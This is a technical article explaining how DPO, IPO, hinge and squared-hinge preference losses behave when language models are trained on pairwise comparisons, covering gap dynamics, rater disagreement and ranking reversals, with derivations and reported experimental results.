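# How squared-error and margin-based preference losses fail when models learn from pairwise comparisons

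## Learning from pairs of responses with a target gap

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons instead of texts to imitate. A human or automatic rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, which gives a preference pair of one chosen and one rejected response. Training then makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

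In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use such pairs, developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that score well on it. Since 2023, many have skipped the reward model and applied a loss, the quantity that training reduces, directly to the probabilities of the two responses. Some of these losses include a target gap, a set amount by which the chosen response should lead. Training with them can fail by leaving the rejected response ahead, shrinking gaps that were already right, or lowering the chosen response's probability while the loss falls.

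### Log-probabilities and gaps

A language model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response, π(y), is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y) = log π(token 1) + log π(token 2 | token 1) + …

Suppose a chosen response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and a rejected response has two with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.10 for the chosen response and 0.20 for the rejected one, so their log-probabilities are −2.30 and −1.61. The raw gap g is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, here −0.69. It is negative because the rejected response is twice as probable.

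These are the numbers before training. A frozen copy of the model at this point, the reference model, serves as the baseline. Suppose that training moves the two probabilities to 0.15 and 0.10. The raw gap is now 0.41, and the gap h measures the change:

h = g − g_ref = 0.41 − (−0.69) = 1.10

The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have tripled, from 1:2 to 3:2, and the natural logarithm of three is about 1.10. At the start of training, h is zero for every pair, whichever response is more probable.

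### The Bradley–Terry model and DPO

The standard statistical account of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a single score r, its reward. The probability that a rater picks response 1 over response 2 depends only on the difference:

p(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

RLHF seeks a model with high average reward, minus a penalty β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The best model under this objective has a known form: it multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned that formula around. If the model is optimal, the reward difference within a pair must equal βh, since the rescaling factor cancels. Putting βh into the Bradley–Terry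 model and taking the negative log-likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

DPO: −log σ(βh) = log(1 + e^(−βh))

With β = 0.1, the example pair starts at a loss of 0.693 and reaches 0.640 when h is 1.10. The loss would keep falling if the gap grew larger.

### Why IPO sets a target

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) starts from that last property. If a share p of raters favors the chosen response, the DPO loss on that pair is lowest when the gap is h = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) also derives this formula. At p = 0.8, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts the best gap from 13.9 to 1.39, which keeps the model closer to the reference model. At p = 1, the best gap is infinite for any β, so the loss is lowest when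 the rejected response has probability zero, and raising β no longer keeps the model close to the reference.

Preference data are often unanimous even when the underlying preferences are not. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 0.8 can easily look like 1 in a small sample. Three independent raters would all choose the better response about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a pair with only one rater always looks unanimous. Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of preference datasets have one rater per pair or publish only the aggregated verdict. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF has some protection because in practice its reward model underfits and never reaches the infinite rewards that such data imply. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

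The proposed remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximizes the average win rate instead of a Bradley–Terry reward. The average win rate is how often a response beats an opponent drawn from the distribution that supplied the pairs. It cannot exceed one, so a finite penalty of strength τ always has an effect. The optimal gap between two responses is the difference of their average win rates divided by τ.

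Nobody observes these win rates directly, but the authors show that a regression on individual labels has the same solution. For an ordered pair of responses the regression target is 1/τ if the first won and 0 if it lost. Each recorded comparison enters twice, once in each order. Seen from the chosen response the target is 1/τ. Seen from the rejected response the target is 0, and the gap is −h, whose square is the same as that of h. The average of the two squared errors is

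½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + a constant

and this is where the target gap c = 1/(2τ) comes from. It lies halfway between 1/τ and 0.

IPO: (h − 1/(2τ))²

With τ = 0.1 the target c is 5, which means multiplying the odds of the chosen response by about 148. In the example pair, the odds would go from 1:2 to 74:1. This is the target for a single label. Where raters disagree, the opposite labels have a target of −c, and the best gap is the average over all labels, (2p − 1)c. For one isolated pair, the two losses compare as follows.

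| Share of raters favoring the chosen response | Best gap under DPO (β = 0.1) | Best gap under IPO (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument only on toy problems. In one, three possible responses had a strict order, and the data included each of the three pairwise comparisons once. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all probability on the top-ranked response at every τ they tried (their notation for DPO's β). IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference model as τ grew.

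Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, later trained six language models from five families with both losses. DPO's gap climbed to between 204 and 629, while IPO's stayed near its target of 5. They also deliberately flipped a fraction of the labels, which by the formula above should give DPO a finite optimum. DPO's final gap fell from 1041 with clean labels to 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% flipped. The gaps with flipped labels are about four times what the formula predicts at β = 0.1, a difference the paper absorbs into one fitted constant, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument does imply the abrupt drop.

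None of this proves that a very large gap is harmful. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concede that early stopping also limits the gap. In theory, DPO's gap grows only with the logarithm of training time.

### Hinge losses and shifted logistic losses

IPO was not the first loss with a target. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, had already used a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line until the lead reaches a margin δ and is zero from there on:

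SLiC-HF: max(0, δ − g), plus a term that raises the probability of a given target text

The SLiC-HF hinge acts on the raw gap g and uses no reference model. The extra term keeps the model near its starting point instead. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, the 2023 paper that introduced the name "hinge-norm", applies the same curve to the gap h. In the small example, g is 0.41 and h is 1.10 after training, so with a margin of 1 the SLiC-HF hinge is 0.59 and the hinge on h is zero.

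Two other methods keep DPO's logistic loss but subtract a margin inside it. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) introduces ODPO, which subtracts an offset Δ that increases with the difference in quality between the two responses. When the offset is zero, ODPO is the same as DPO.

ODPO: −log σ(βh − Δ)

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, subtract a constant γ and drop the reference model. They also divide each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, so that length alone does not lower the score:

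SimPO: −log σ(βa − γ), where a is the difference of the two averages

A margin inside a logistic loss constrains the gap less strictly than IPO's target does. When βh equals Δ exactly, the ODPO loss is still 0.693, and it keeps falling as βh increases further. Xu and colleagues observe that a similar margin, used in training Llama 2, shifts the curve but still allows the gap to grow without bound. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, treat SimPO's γ as a hypothetical reference model in which every chosen response already leads the rejected one by the same constant.

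*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts most of these losses into one form, f(βh), where f is convex and slopes downward at zero. The downward slope ensures that every pair initially pushes in favor of its chosen response. The logistic function log(1 + e^(−z)) gives DPO, (z − 1)² gives IPO, and max(0, 1 − z) gives the hinge. ODPO also fits if f may shift from pair to pair. SimPO and the original SLiC-HF fit only loosely, since they apply their functions to a and g rather than h.

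Near h = 0, any smooth f is approximately a parabola, so early in training DPO behaves much like IPO with a suitably adjusted β. At larger h, the logistic loss continues to fall, the hinge loss is flat, and the squared loss rises again, so IPO reduces a gap that has grown too large. Tang and colleagues still expect the logistic loss to behave reasonably well in practice because real preferences are almost never unanimous, but this helps only if the data record the disagreement.

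Papers write the squared loss with different notation, so the same parameter value can give different targets. In Tang and colleagues' notation, the loss is smallest at h = 1/β, so β = 0.1 gives a target of 10, twice the target that τ = 0.1 gives in IPO. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) writes the IPO target as 1/(2β) and stresses that it is the same for every pair, whatever the true difference in quality.

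### Reversed ordering, gap collapse and three separate questions

One kind of failure is reversed ordering, in which a trained model ranks a response above one that is better according to the comparisons or the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small synthetic example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The dataset compared the first and third responses 50 times and each of the other two pairs 5 times. DPO and IPO both ranked the best response last. Neither did so when each pair was compared ten times.

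In gap collapse, a learned gap ends near zero or far below its target even though the labels favor the chosen response. Some of the runs by Xu and colleagues look like this. IPO's target gap was 5, but its learned gap ended at about 0 on the full MATH dataset of competition problems and at 1.1 on the programming dataset MBPP. Xu and colleagues count these runs as support for their theory because DPO's gaps were in the hundreds. The runs do support the claim that IPO's gap stays bounded, but they also show that a bounded gap can end far from its target.

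We can judge whether training on a pair has worked by checking whether the gap has grown, whether the chosen response has a higher raw probability than the rejected one, and whether the chosen response's probability has risen. These checks can have different results, as four possible outcomes for the example pair show.

| Model | π(chosen) | π(rejected) | Raw gap g | Gap h | Gap grown? | Chosen ahead? | Chosen risen? |
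|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 0 | | no | |
| A | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.10 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.41 | 0.29 | yes | no | yes |
| C | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 1.61 | yes | yes | no |
| D | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.47 | yes | no | no |

Chen and colleagues define reward accuracy as the share of pairs with a positive gap, and ranking accuracy as the share in which the model gives the chosen response a higher raw probability than the rejected one. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive samples from the model itself, not from its ratio to the reference model. Most of the preference-tuned models they examined ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. On one validation set, four well-known open models scored between 40% and 42%. Length explains part of this, since chosen responses tend to be longer and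 every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. But Meng and colleagues averaged log-probability over tokens and still found that, after DPO, the chosen response scored higher in only about half of the training pairs. These models were trained with DPO or RLHF, so losses without a target can also produce a positive gap while the rejected response remains more probable.

These losses have the least control over whether the chosen response's own probability rises. Multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor doesn't change h, so it doesn't change the DPO loss, the IPO loss or the hinge on h. Of the four models in the table, C has the lowest DPO loss and the lowest IPO loss at a target of 5. But its chosen response is half as probable as it was before training, and most of the probability that the pair lost has gone to responses that no rater compared.

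## How hard each loss pushes as the gap grows

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If a loss depends on a pair only through its gap h, the chain rule splits the step into three factors:

step = learning rate × w(h) × (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected))

The last factor is the direction that widens the gap fastest. It is the same for every loss, and it doesn't depend on the reference model because that model's probabilities are constants. The choice of loss affects only the update weight w(h), which is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap. A positive weight widens the gap, a weight of zero produces no update from the pair, and a negative weight narrows the gap.

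When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor from DPO, so that every pair pushed equally hard at any gap, they found that the language model could degenerate.

### The weights compared

The table gives the update weights of the losses from the previous section and of the squared hinge, max(0, c − h)², which penalizes only gaps below the target c. The numbers assume β = 0.1, c = 5, and an offset Δ of 0.5, so the shifted logistic's margin is also at a gap of 5 (Δ/β). Each row shows the weight relative to its value at h = 0, because multiplying a loss by a constant only has the effect of changing the learning rate.

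| Loss | Update weight w(h) | h = −5 | h = 0 | h = 4 | h = 10 | h = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | βσ(−βh) | 1.24 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Shifted logistic (ODPO) | βσ(Δ − βh) | 1.17 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Hinge | 1 below c, 0 above | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | 2(c − h) | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −9 |
| Squared-hinge | 2·max(0, c − h) | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

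DPO's weight shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. The shifted logistic has the same curve, moved to the right by Δ/β, so an ODPO pair behaves like a DPO pair that started with a gap 5 smaller. Amini and colleagues introduced the offset because the Bradley–Terry model gives only the probability that one response wins, not how much better it is. The offset keeps the weight high for longer on pairs with a large quality difference.

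Every gap starts at zero, so under any of these losses with a common target or offset, all pairs push equally hard at first and differ only as their gaps spread out. The exception is the *SLiC-HF* hinge on the raw gap, which *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also uses. Under that loss, a pair that the model already separates by more than the margin contributes nothing, even at the first step.

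### Past the target, the squared loss reverses

Only the squared loss has a negative weight in the table. The example pair from the previous section had odds of 1:2 before training and would have odds of 74:1 at the target gap of 5. If its gap has reached 7, its odds are about 548:1 and the weight is 2(5 − 7) = −4, so the next step makes the chosen response less probable relative to the rejected one. The model already orders the pair correctly, but this step moves it in the same direction as it would if the label favored the rejected response.

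The reversal grows with the overshoot. At h = 10 the IPO loss is 25, the same as at h = 0, when the model had learned nothing about the pair. Beyond h = 10, a well-separated pair has a higher loss and produces a stronger push than a pair at h = 0.

The squared loss pushes correct pairs back together once their gap passes the target. Tang and colleagues present this as a benefit, since it keeps the model near the reference model. They repeated the three-response problem of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues with six losses. At β = 1, the logistic loss and two others whose weights fade without reaching zero still drove the model to produce only the top response. The squared loss, the hinge and the squared hinge kept it closer to the reference. But the hinge and the squared hinge never have a negative weight, so a weight of zero past the target is enough to limit the gap without pushing correct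 pairs back together.

A loss can also push back gently once the gap passes its target. *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a function of the form −z·e^(−z) with z = βh, which is lowest at h = 1/β. Its update weight is β(1 − βh)e^(−βh). Past the target the weight is negative, but it never exceeds 14% of its starting size, and it fades as the gap grows further. At h = −2/β, however, the weight is 22 times its starting size, compared with three times for a squared loss with the same target. A few badly ordered or mislabeled pairs could therefore dominate a training step.

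### One pair trained on its own

Xu and colleagues work out how the gap h changes over time in the simplest case, a model with one prompt and two possible responses. They treat training as continuous and scale time to absorb the learning rate, so the gap changes at the rate dh/dt = w(h).

For DPO this is dh/dt = β/(1 + e^(βh)). Substituting u = e^(βh) gives

du/dt = β²u/(1 + u), so (1 + 1/u) du = β² dt

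Training starts at h = 0, where u = 1, and integrating from there gives

u + log u = 1 + β²t

For large t, the logarithm on the left is negligible, so u ≈ β²t and h ≈ (1/β) log(β²t). The gap grows without bound, but ever more slowly.

For IPO, Xu and colleagues multiply the loss by τ², which turns it into (τh − ½)². The target stays at 1/(2τ) and only the speed changes. The equation is dh/dt = τ − 2τ²h, and its solution from h = 0 is

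h = (1/(2τ)) · (1 − e^(−2τ²t))

The distance to the target shrinks by the same proportion in each unit of time. With β = τ = 0.1, the two losses start out similar but later differ.

| Time t | DPO gap | IPO gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 5.0 |

Once the DPO gap is large, it grows by about 23 with each tenfold increase in time. With a hinge loss, the gap would grow at a constant rate until it reached its target, then stop. With a squared hinge, it would follow the IPO curve exactly, because the two losses are identical below the target and the IPO curve never crosses the target.

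If an IPO pair is trained alone, its weight therefore becomes negative only if a step is large enough to carry the gap past the target. The next step then moves the gap back. In a real model, updates from other pairs can also push a gap past its target, because all pairs share the same parameters.

### When raters disagree

The same weights show where the gap settles when a share p of the labels favors one response and the rest favor the other. An opposite label acts on −h instead of h, so the gap is stable where the two pushes cancel:

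p·w(h) = (1 − p)·w(−h)

Solving this balance for h gives the best gaps from the previous section. For DPO, σ(βh)/σ(−βh) = e^(βh), so h = log(p/(1 − p))/β. For IPO, p(c − h) = (1 − p)(c + h), so h = (2p − 1)c = (2p − 1)/(2τ).

With the hinge, both kinds of label push with weight 1 while the gap is between −c and c, so the more common label sets the direction and the gap moves all the way to c. The squared hinge balances at the same gap as IPO, because any disagreement among labels puts the solution below the target, where the two losses are identical. The table adds these losses to the earlier comparison, again with β = τ = 0.1. For the shifted logistic, the offset of 0.5 is assumed to apply whichever response a label favors.

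| Loss | p = 0.55 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 2.0 | 22.0 | 69.1 | infinite |
| Shifted logistic (ODPO) | 2.7 | 26.3 | 74.1 | infinite |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.99 | 5 |
| Squared-hinge | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.99 | 5 or more |
| Hinge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 or more |

IPO barely distinguishes strong preferences from even stronger ones. When agreement among raters rises from 90% to 99.9%, the odds rise from 9:1 to 999:1. The DPO gap triples, but the IPO gap grows by only a quarter. Tuning β or τ does not change these ratios. With the hinge loss, a bare majority leads to the same gap as near-unanimity.

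Whether this is a fault depends on what the gap is meant to represent. IPO's gap is designed to follow the win rate, not the log-odds. DPO's wide spread is not obviously better. At β = 0.1 and a 90% preference, DPO multiplies the odds of the chosen response by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, while IPO multiplies them by 55.

Mislabeled pairs have the same effect as disagreement, so they also give DPO a finite gap. For IPO, Xu and colleagues show that flipped labels lower the gap that training settles at but don't change the rate of approach, which stays at 2τ². Their derivation replaces the random mix of labels in each batch with its average, which is exact only for very large batches, but they used batches of four pairs.

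### Do the measured gaps match?

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 MATH problems. With DPO, the gap was 1540 after 2000 steps, while with IPO it oscillated around 5. This is strong evidence that the gap has a limit under IPO but not under DPO. The evidence for the exact curves is much weaker.

Logarithmic growth is too slow to produce a gap of 1540 at β = 0.1. It would take a time of about 10⁶⁹ in the units of the table above, where a gap of 5 takes about 115. Even with Xu and colleagues' fitted constant, which replaces β by β/4.4 for these runs, it would take about 10¹⁸. They fitted the form of the one-pair solution to the measured curve, and it accounted for 85% of the variance. In smaller tests with 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt, a logarithm fitted better than a straight line in two cases and worse in the third, and they call that result inconclusive.

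One likely reason is that they used the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of that parameter's recent gradient size. If the update weights of all pairs shrink together, Adam largely compensates, so the steps stay about the same size. Xu and colleagues accept that Adam changes the speed of training, but claim that it preserves the gap at which a weight is zero and the sign of the weight on either side.

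For IPO, the most direct test is to change τ and see whether the gap follows. They trained for 1000 steps at five settings.

| τ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted gap, 1/(2τ) | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Measured gap | 45.9 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

The prediction holds well for large targets but fails at the two smallest, where halving the target from 5 to 2.5 raised the measured gap. The average error is 33%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap at 2.5 to measurement noise, which is plausible because four repetitions at τ = 0.1 with different random seeds gave 4.9, 4.9, 6.0 and 7.1. But if noise can move the gap by 2, we can hardly tell a target of 5 from one of 3 using these runs. Across six other models, the final IPO gap ranged from 0.5 to 7.2.

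The largest discrepancies come from the full MBPP dataset and three full mathematics datasets, MATH, GSM8K and AIME. With 10% of the labels flipped, the formulas predict a gap of 22 for DPO and 4 for IPO.

| Training data | DPO | IPO (predicted: 5) | DPO, 10% flipped | IPO, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (11,600 examples) | 465 | 0.4 | 44 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K (7,000) | 257 | 8.5 | 41 | 7.1 |
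| MBPP (374) | 160 | 1.1 | 46 | 0.3 |
| AIME (30) | 15 | −0.3 | 8.8 | −0.4 |

DPO does well here. Flipping labels reduces its gap to between 41 and 46 on the three larger datasets, about twice the predicted value each time. On MATH, flipping labels raises IPO's gap, which should have fallen by a fifth.

A gap near 0 does not confirm a predicted 5, since an untrained model also has a gap of zero. DPO reached a gap of 465 on the same training schedule, so the model could tell these responses apart. Training may have been too short, since 3000 steps of four pairs make only about one pass through the MATH data, compared with eight passes in the 1000-step runs on 500 problems. But that schedule was long enough for DPO, and IPO reached 8.5 on GSM8K in fewer than two passes. If disagreement between labels were the cause, a gap of 0.4 would imply p = 0.54, which is hard to believe when each pair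 contains a correct solution and an incorrect one.

Pairs may limit each other's gaps during training, an effect that the one-pair equation leaves out by design and that Xu and colleagues analyze separately. Alternatively, the MATH figure of 0.4 may be a raw gap rather than one measured against the reference model. In their test with several responses per prompt, Xu and colleagues list gaps of 80 to 106 at the start of training. A gap measured against the reference model is zero at that point by definition, so at least those values seem to be raw gaps. If the MATH figure is one too, its predicted end point is 5 plus the reference model's own raw gap, and 0.4 may or may not match it. An average near zero can also hide pairs far above and far below it, which the individual gaps would reveal.

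### The hinge's flat weight

The hinge avoids the reversal, but below the target its push doesn't depend on how badly a pair is ordered. With a target of 5, it pushes equally hard on a pair with a gap of 4 and a pair with a gap of −10. The squared hinge pushes 15 times as hard on the second pair as on the first, and DPO with β = 0.1 pushes 1.8 times as hard.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* that this flatness can stall training. They study binary classifiers instead of language-model preferences, and measure performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Each training batch contains B positives and B negatives, and the loss compares all B² positive-negative pairs.

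When every pair in the batch falls short of the target, the hinge loss gives them all a weight of 1, and the sum over pairs simplifies to the average gradient of the positives minus the average gradient of the negatives. The step therefore doesn't depend on which examples are ranked badly. The squared hinge adds a second term that raises low-scoring positives more than other positives and lowers high-scoring negatives more than other negatives.

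Their variance argument concerns what happens when the average step makes little progress on the worst pairs. They take the direction in parameter space that most quickly reduces the loss on severely misranked pairs. If the average step barely moves along it, the random differences between batches must do the work. The variance of that random movement has two parts:

variance = (variation between individual examples)/B + (variation specific to pairings)/B²

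Normally the first part, which scales as 1/B, dominates. It vanishes if every positive contributes the same amount along this direction, averaged over the negatives it is paired with, and every negative does too, averaged over its positives. Only the second part then remains. The number of steps a random walk needs to cover a given distance is inversely proportional to its variance, so the time to escape grows like B² instead of B, which is about 32 times as long when B = 32. When every pair falls short of the target, the hinge can lose this random movement entirely, while the squared-hinge keeps the 1/B part as long as scores vary within each class.

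To illustrate the effect, Chen, Yang and colleagues simulated a point that needs noise to cross a barrier. Within the time allowed, 76% of runs crossed with 1/B noise and 3% with 1/B² noise. The simulation compared two noise levels and did not involve training with a hinge or squared-hinge loss, so these percentages are not success rates for the two losses.

The variance argument also does not apply to ordinary preference training, where each rejected response is compared only with the chosen response to the same prompt. A batch of B pairs therefore contains B separate comparisons instead of B² overlapping ones, and the average of B independent contributions has a variance proportional to 1/B under any loss. The point about flat weights still applies, because it concerns single pairs.

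The results from real training runs are consistent with the argument for the squared-hinge loss, with one qualification. The table shows AUC in percent, where 50 is chance, for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, doesn't use pairs.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Hinge | Logistic | Squared | Squared-hinge |
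|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 86.0 | 70.9 | 77.8 | 84.9 | 86.9 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 80.0 | 64.0 | 75.0 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| SNLI | 96.7 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| WANLI | 86.5 | 62.2 | 71.1 | 86.6 | 86.4 |

The hinge trails the squared-hinge by 16 to 24 points. Much of this difference comes from a poor start, since a first phase of cross-entropy training lifts the hinge to 83.2 on the first task and 82.7 on the last. The hinge ranks first on one of the image tasks. The plain squared loss does about as well as the squared-hinge, although it pushes well-separated pairs back together. In these tasks, the benefit comes mostly from pushing harder on bad pairs, and leaving well-separated pairs alone adds at most two points.

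### Which losses end in the right order

A loss can push each pair's gap by a reasonable amount and still produce a wrong ranking, because the gaps within a group of responses constrain each other. For example, response A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C.

Suppose raters compare three responses, A, B and C, and see each pair equally often. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 55%, and A beats C in 65%. With a target of 5, the hinge loss on each pair alone is lowest at a gap of 5, but the three gaps can't all be 5 because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The total loss is lowest when A is ahead of both others by 5 and B and C are level, even though raters prefer B to C. More data would not fix this collapsed gap. On the same data, IPO and the squared hinge put A ahead of B by 1.0 and B ahead of C by 0.5, while DPO gives gaps of about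 4.1 and 2.0.

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove the general result for classification. They call a loss consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the ranking error for any data distribution, given unlimited data and no restriction on the scores. The logistic and squared-hinge losses are consistent, but the hinge loss is not. These results are relevant to preferences because, in their setting, the odds that one of two examples is the positive one have the Bradley–Terry form.

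By contrast, almost any sensible loss gets the order right for a single pair. Tang and colleagues cite an older theorem showing that a smooth convex loss with a downward slope at zero always recovers the majority preference if the model can choose each pair's prediction freely. A language model can't choose them freely because it assigns one probability to each response. Gao and Zhou show that once every item has a single score, this kind of condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

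Their sufficient condition requires a loss that never rises. The plain squared loss rises past its target, so the theorem does not cover it, but a short calculation shows that its exact minimum still gives the right order in their setting. Let the target be 1, and let m₊ and m₋ be the average scores of positives and negatives. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each example's best score is a weighted average of m₋ + 1 and m₊ − 1. The likelier the example is to be positive, the more weight m₋ + 1 gets. At the minimum, the average lead m₊ − m₋ cannot exceed 1, because shrinking all scores would otherwise lower the loss. So m₋ + 1 is larger than m₊ − 1, and scores rise with the probability of being positive. The calculation assumes that every example faces the same mix of opponents, which was not true of the three responses in the previous section, where IPO ranked the best one last.

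Consistency in this sense guarantees little for a real network, because its scores are restricted. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) consider models that cannot separate some pairs, such as two near-synonymous responses, by more than a tiny amount. On such a pair, a model that scores everything equally has nearly the lowest loss available without ranking the pair correctly. They prove that no standard loss without a margin gives a useful guarantee for these models, and that subtracting a margin inside the loss restores the guarantee, with an extra term for the model's inability to meet the margin.

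They also compare how this guarantee weakens when a model's largest possible lead, K, is below the margin γ. For a hinge raised to the power k, the best bound on the share of misranked pairs is (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k. With K = 1 and γ = 3, this is 0.56 for the squared hinge and 0.42 for the cubic hinge, compared with 0.70 for the logistic loss with β = 1. The bounds are lower for losses that push harder on bad pairs, which agrees with the classification results. But tossing a coin would misrank about 50% of pairs, fewer than the 56% that the squared-hinge bound allows, so these bounds cannot predict actual error rates.

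### The squared-hinge on language-model preferences

Mohri and Zhong tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. With a margin of 1, DPO ranked 71.6% of pairs correctly, IPO 94.5% and the cubic hinge 99.7%. They did not train a model with the squared hinge. Human raters often disagree about such replies, so accuracy near 100% more likely reflects how closely a model fits its training labels than how well it judges new pairs.

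Tang and colleagues trained the squared-hinge on preferences, under the name "truncated quadratic". In one experiment, they used a large preference model to relabel a dataset of summaries and then to judge smaller models trained with six losses at many values of β. All the losses reached a similar peak win rate at a similar distance from the reference model. Most peaked near β = 10, but the squared loss and the squared-hinge peaked near β = 1, as expected from their stronger pull toward the reference model. In a second experiment, they trained the models on human labels and used the language model PaLM 2 to compare the models' summaries. The six losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

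Removing the reversal did not appear to help in these experiments, but they are a weak test of whether it does. The squared loss and the squared hinge are the same function below the target, so their results can differ only if many pairs overshoot it. Tang and colleagues report win rates and distances from the reference model, which do not show how many pairs overshot.

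## How one target for every pair shrinks gaps and reverses rankings

The three gaps in the hinge example could not all be 5, and IPO faces the same constraint. A gap is the difference between two scores, where a response's score s is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability:

h = s(chosen) − s(rejected), with s(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

Gaps along a ranking therefore add up, but IPO sets the same target c for every pair on which raters agree, whether the two responses are close in quality or at opposite ends of the ranking.

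Suppose training can give each response any score and runs until the loss reaches its minimum. A real model has less freedom because its responses share parameters, which causes further errors. The numbers below use β = τ = 0.1, so the target is 5.

### Longer rankings have smaller gaps

Take n responses in a strict order on which all raters agree, with every pair compared equally often. IPO then minimizes the sum of (s_i − s_j − c)² over all pairs in which i is the better response. The response in place k has n − k responses below it and k − 1 above it, so setting the derivative with respect to its score to zero gives

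n·s_k − (sum of all scores) = c(n − k) − c(k − 1)

Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the sum of the scores to zero. Then s_k = c(n + 1 − 2k)/n, and the scores of neighbors in the ranking are 2c/n apart.

| Number of responses | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between neighbors | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Gap between first and last | 5 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

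When the labels are unanimous, IPO multiplies the odds of each response against the next-ranked one by 2.7 if there are ten responses, but by 148 if those two are the only ones.

The gaps shrink because the squared loss has a negative update weight beyond the target. Responses far apart in the ranking overshoot their target gap of 5, so the loss pulls them together, and the responses between them move closer too. The squared hinge does not pull them together. Its loss is zero whenever each response leads the next by at least 5, which puts the first of ten responses at least 45 ahead of the last. DPO has no finite minimum here, and all its gaps grow without limit.

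Small gaps between neighbors are also necessary for a limit that IPO was designed to provide. The first response never leads the last by more than 2c, or 10, however many responses there are, so the model stays fairly close to the reference model. A lead of 45 would multiply the odds of the first response over the last by about 10¹⁹.

Many datasets avoid the problem because they have only one pair per prompt, and with free scores, a single pair can always reach its target. One example is UltraFeedback Binarized, which keeps two of the four responses originally collected for each prompt. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on it in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*.

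### Uneven comparison counts can reverse a pair

If some pairs appear more often than others, IPO can also get the order wrong. Let the true order be A, B, C, D, and let every label be correct. Raters compare A with B, C with D, and A with D W times each, but they compare B with C only once. Writing x, y and z for the gaps A–B, B–C and C–D, the loss is

W(x − c)² + W(z − c)² + W(x + y + z − c)² + (y − c)²

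The first and last gaps play the same role, so x = z at the minimum. Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives

3x + y = 2c and W(2x + y − c) + (y − c) = 0

Substituting x = (2c − y)/3 into the second equation gives the gap between B and C:

y = c(3 − W)/(3 + W)

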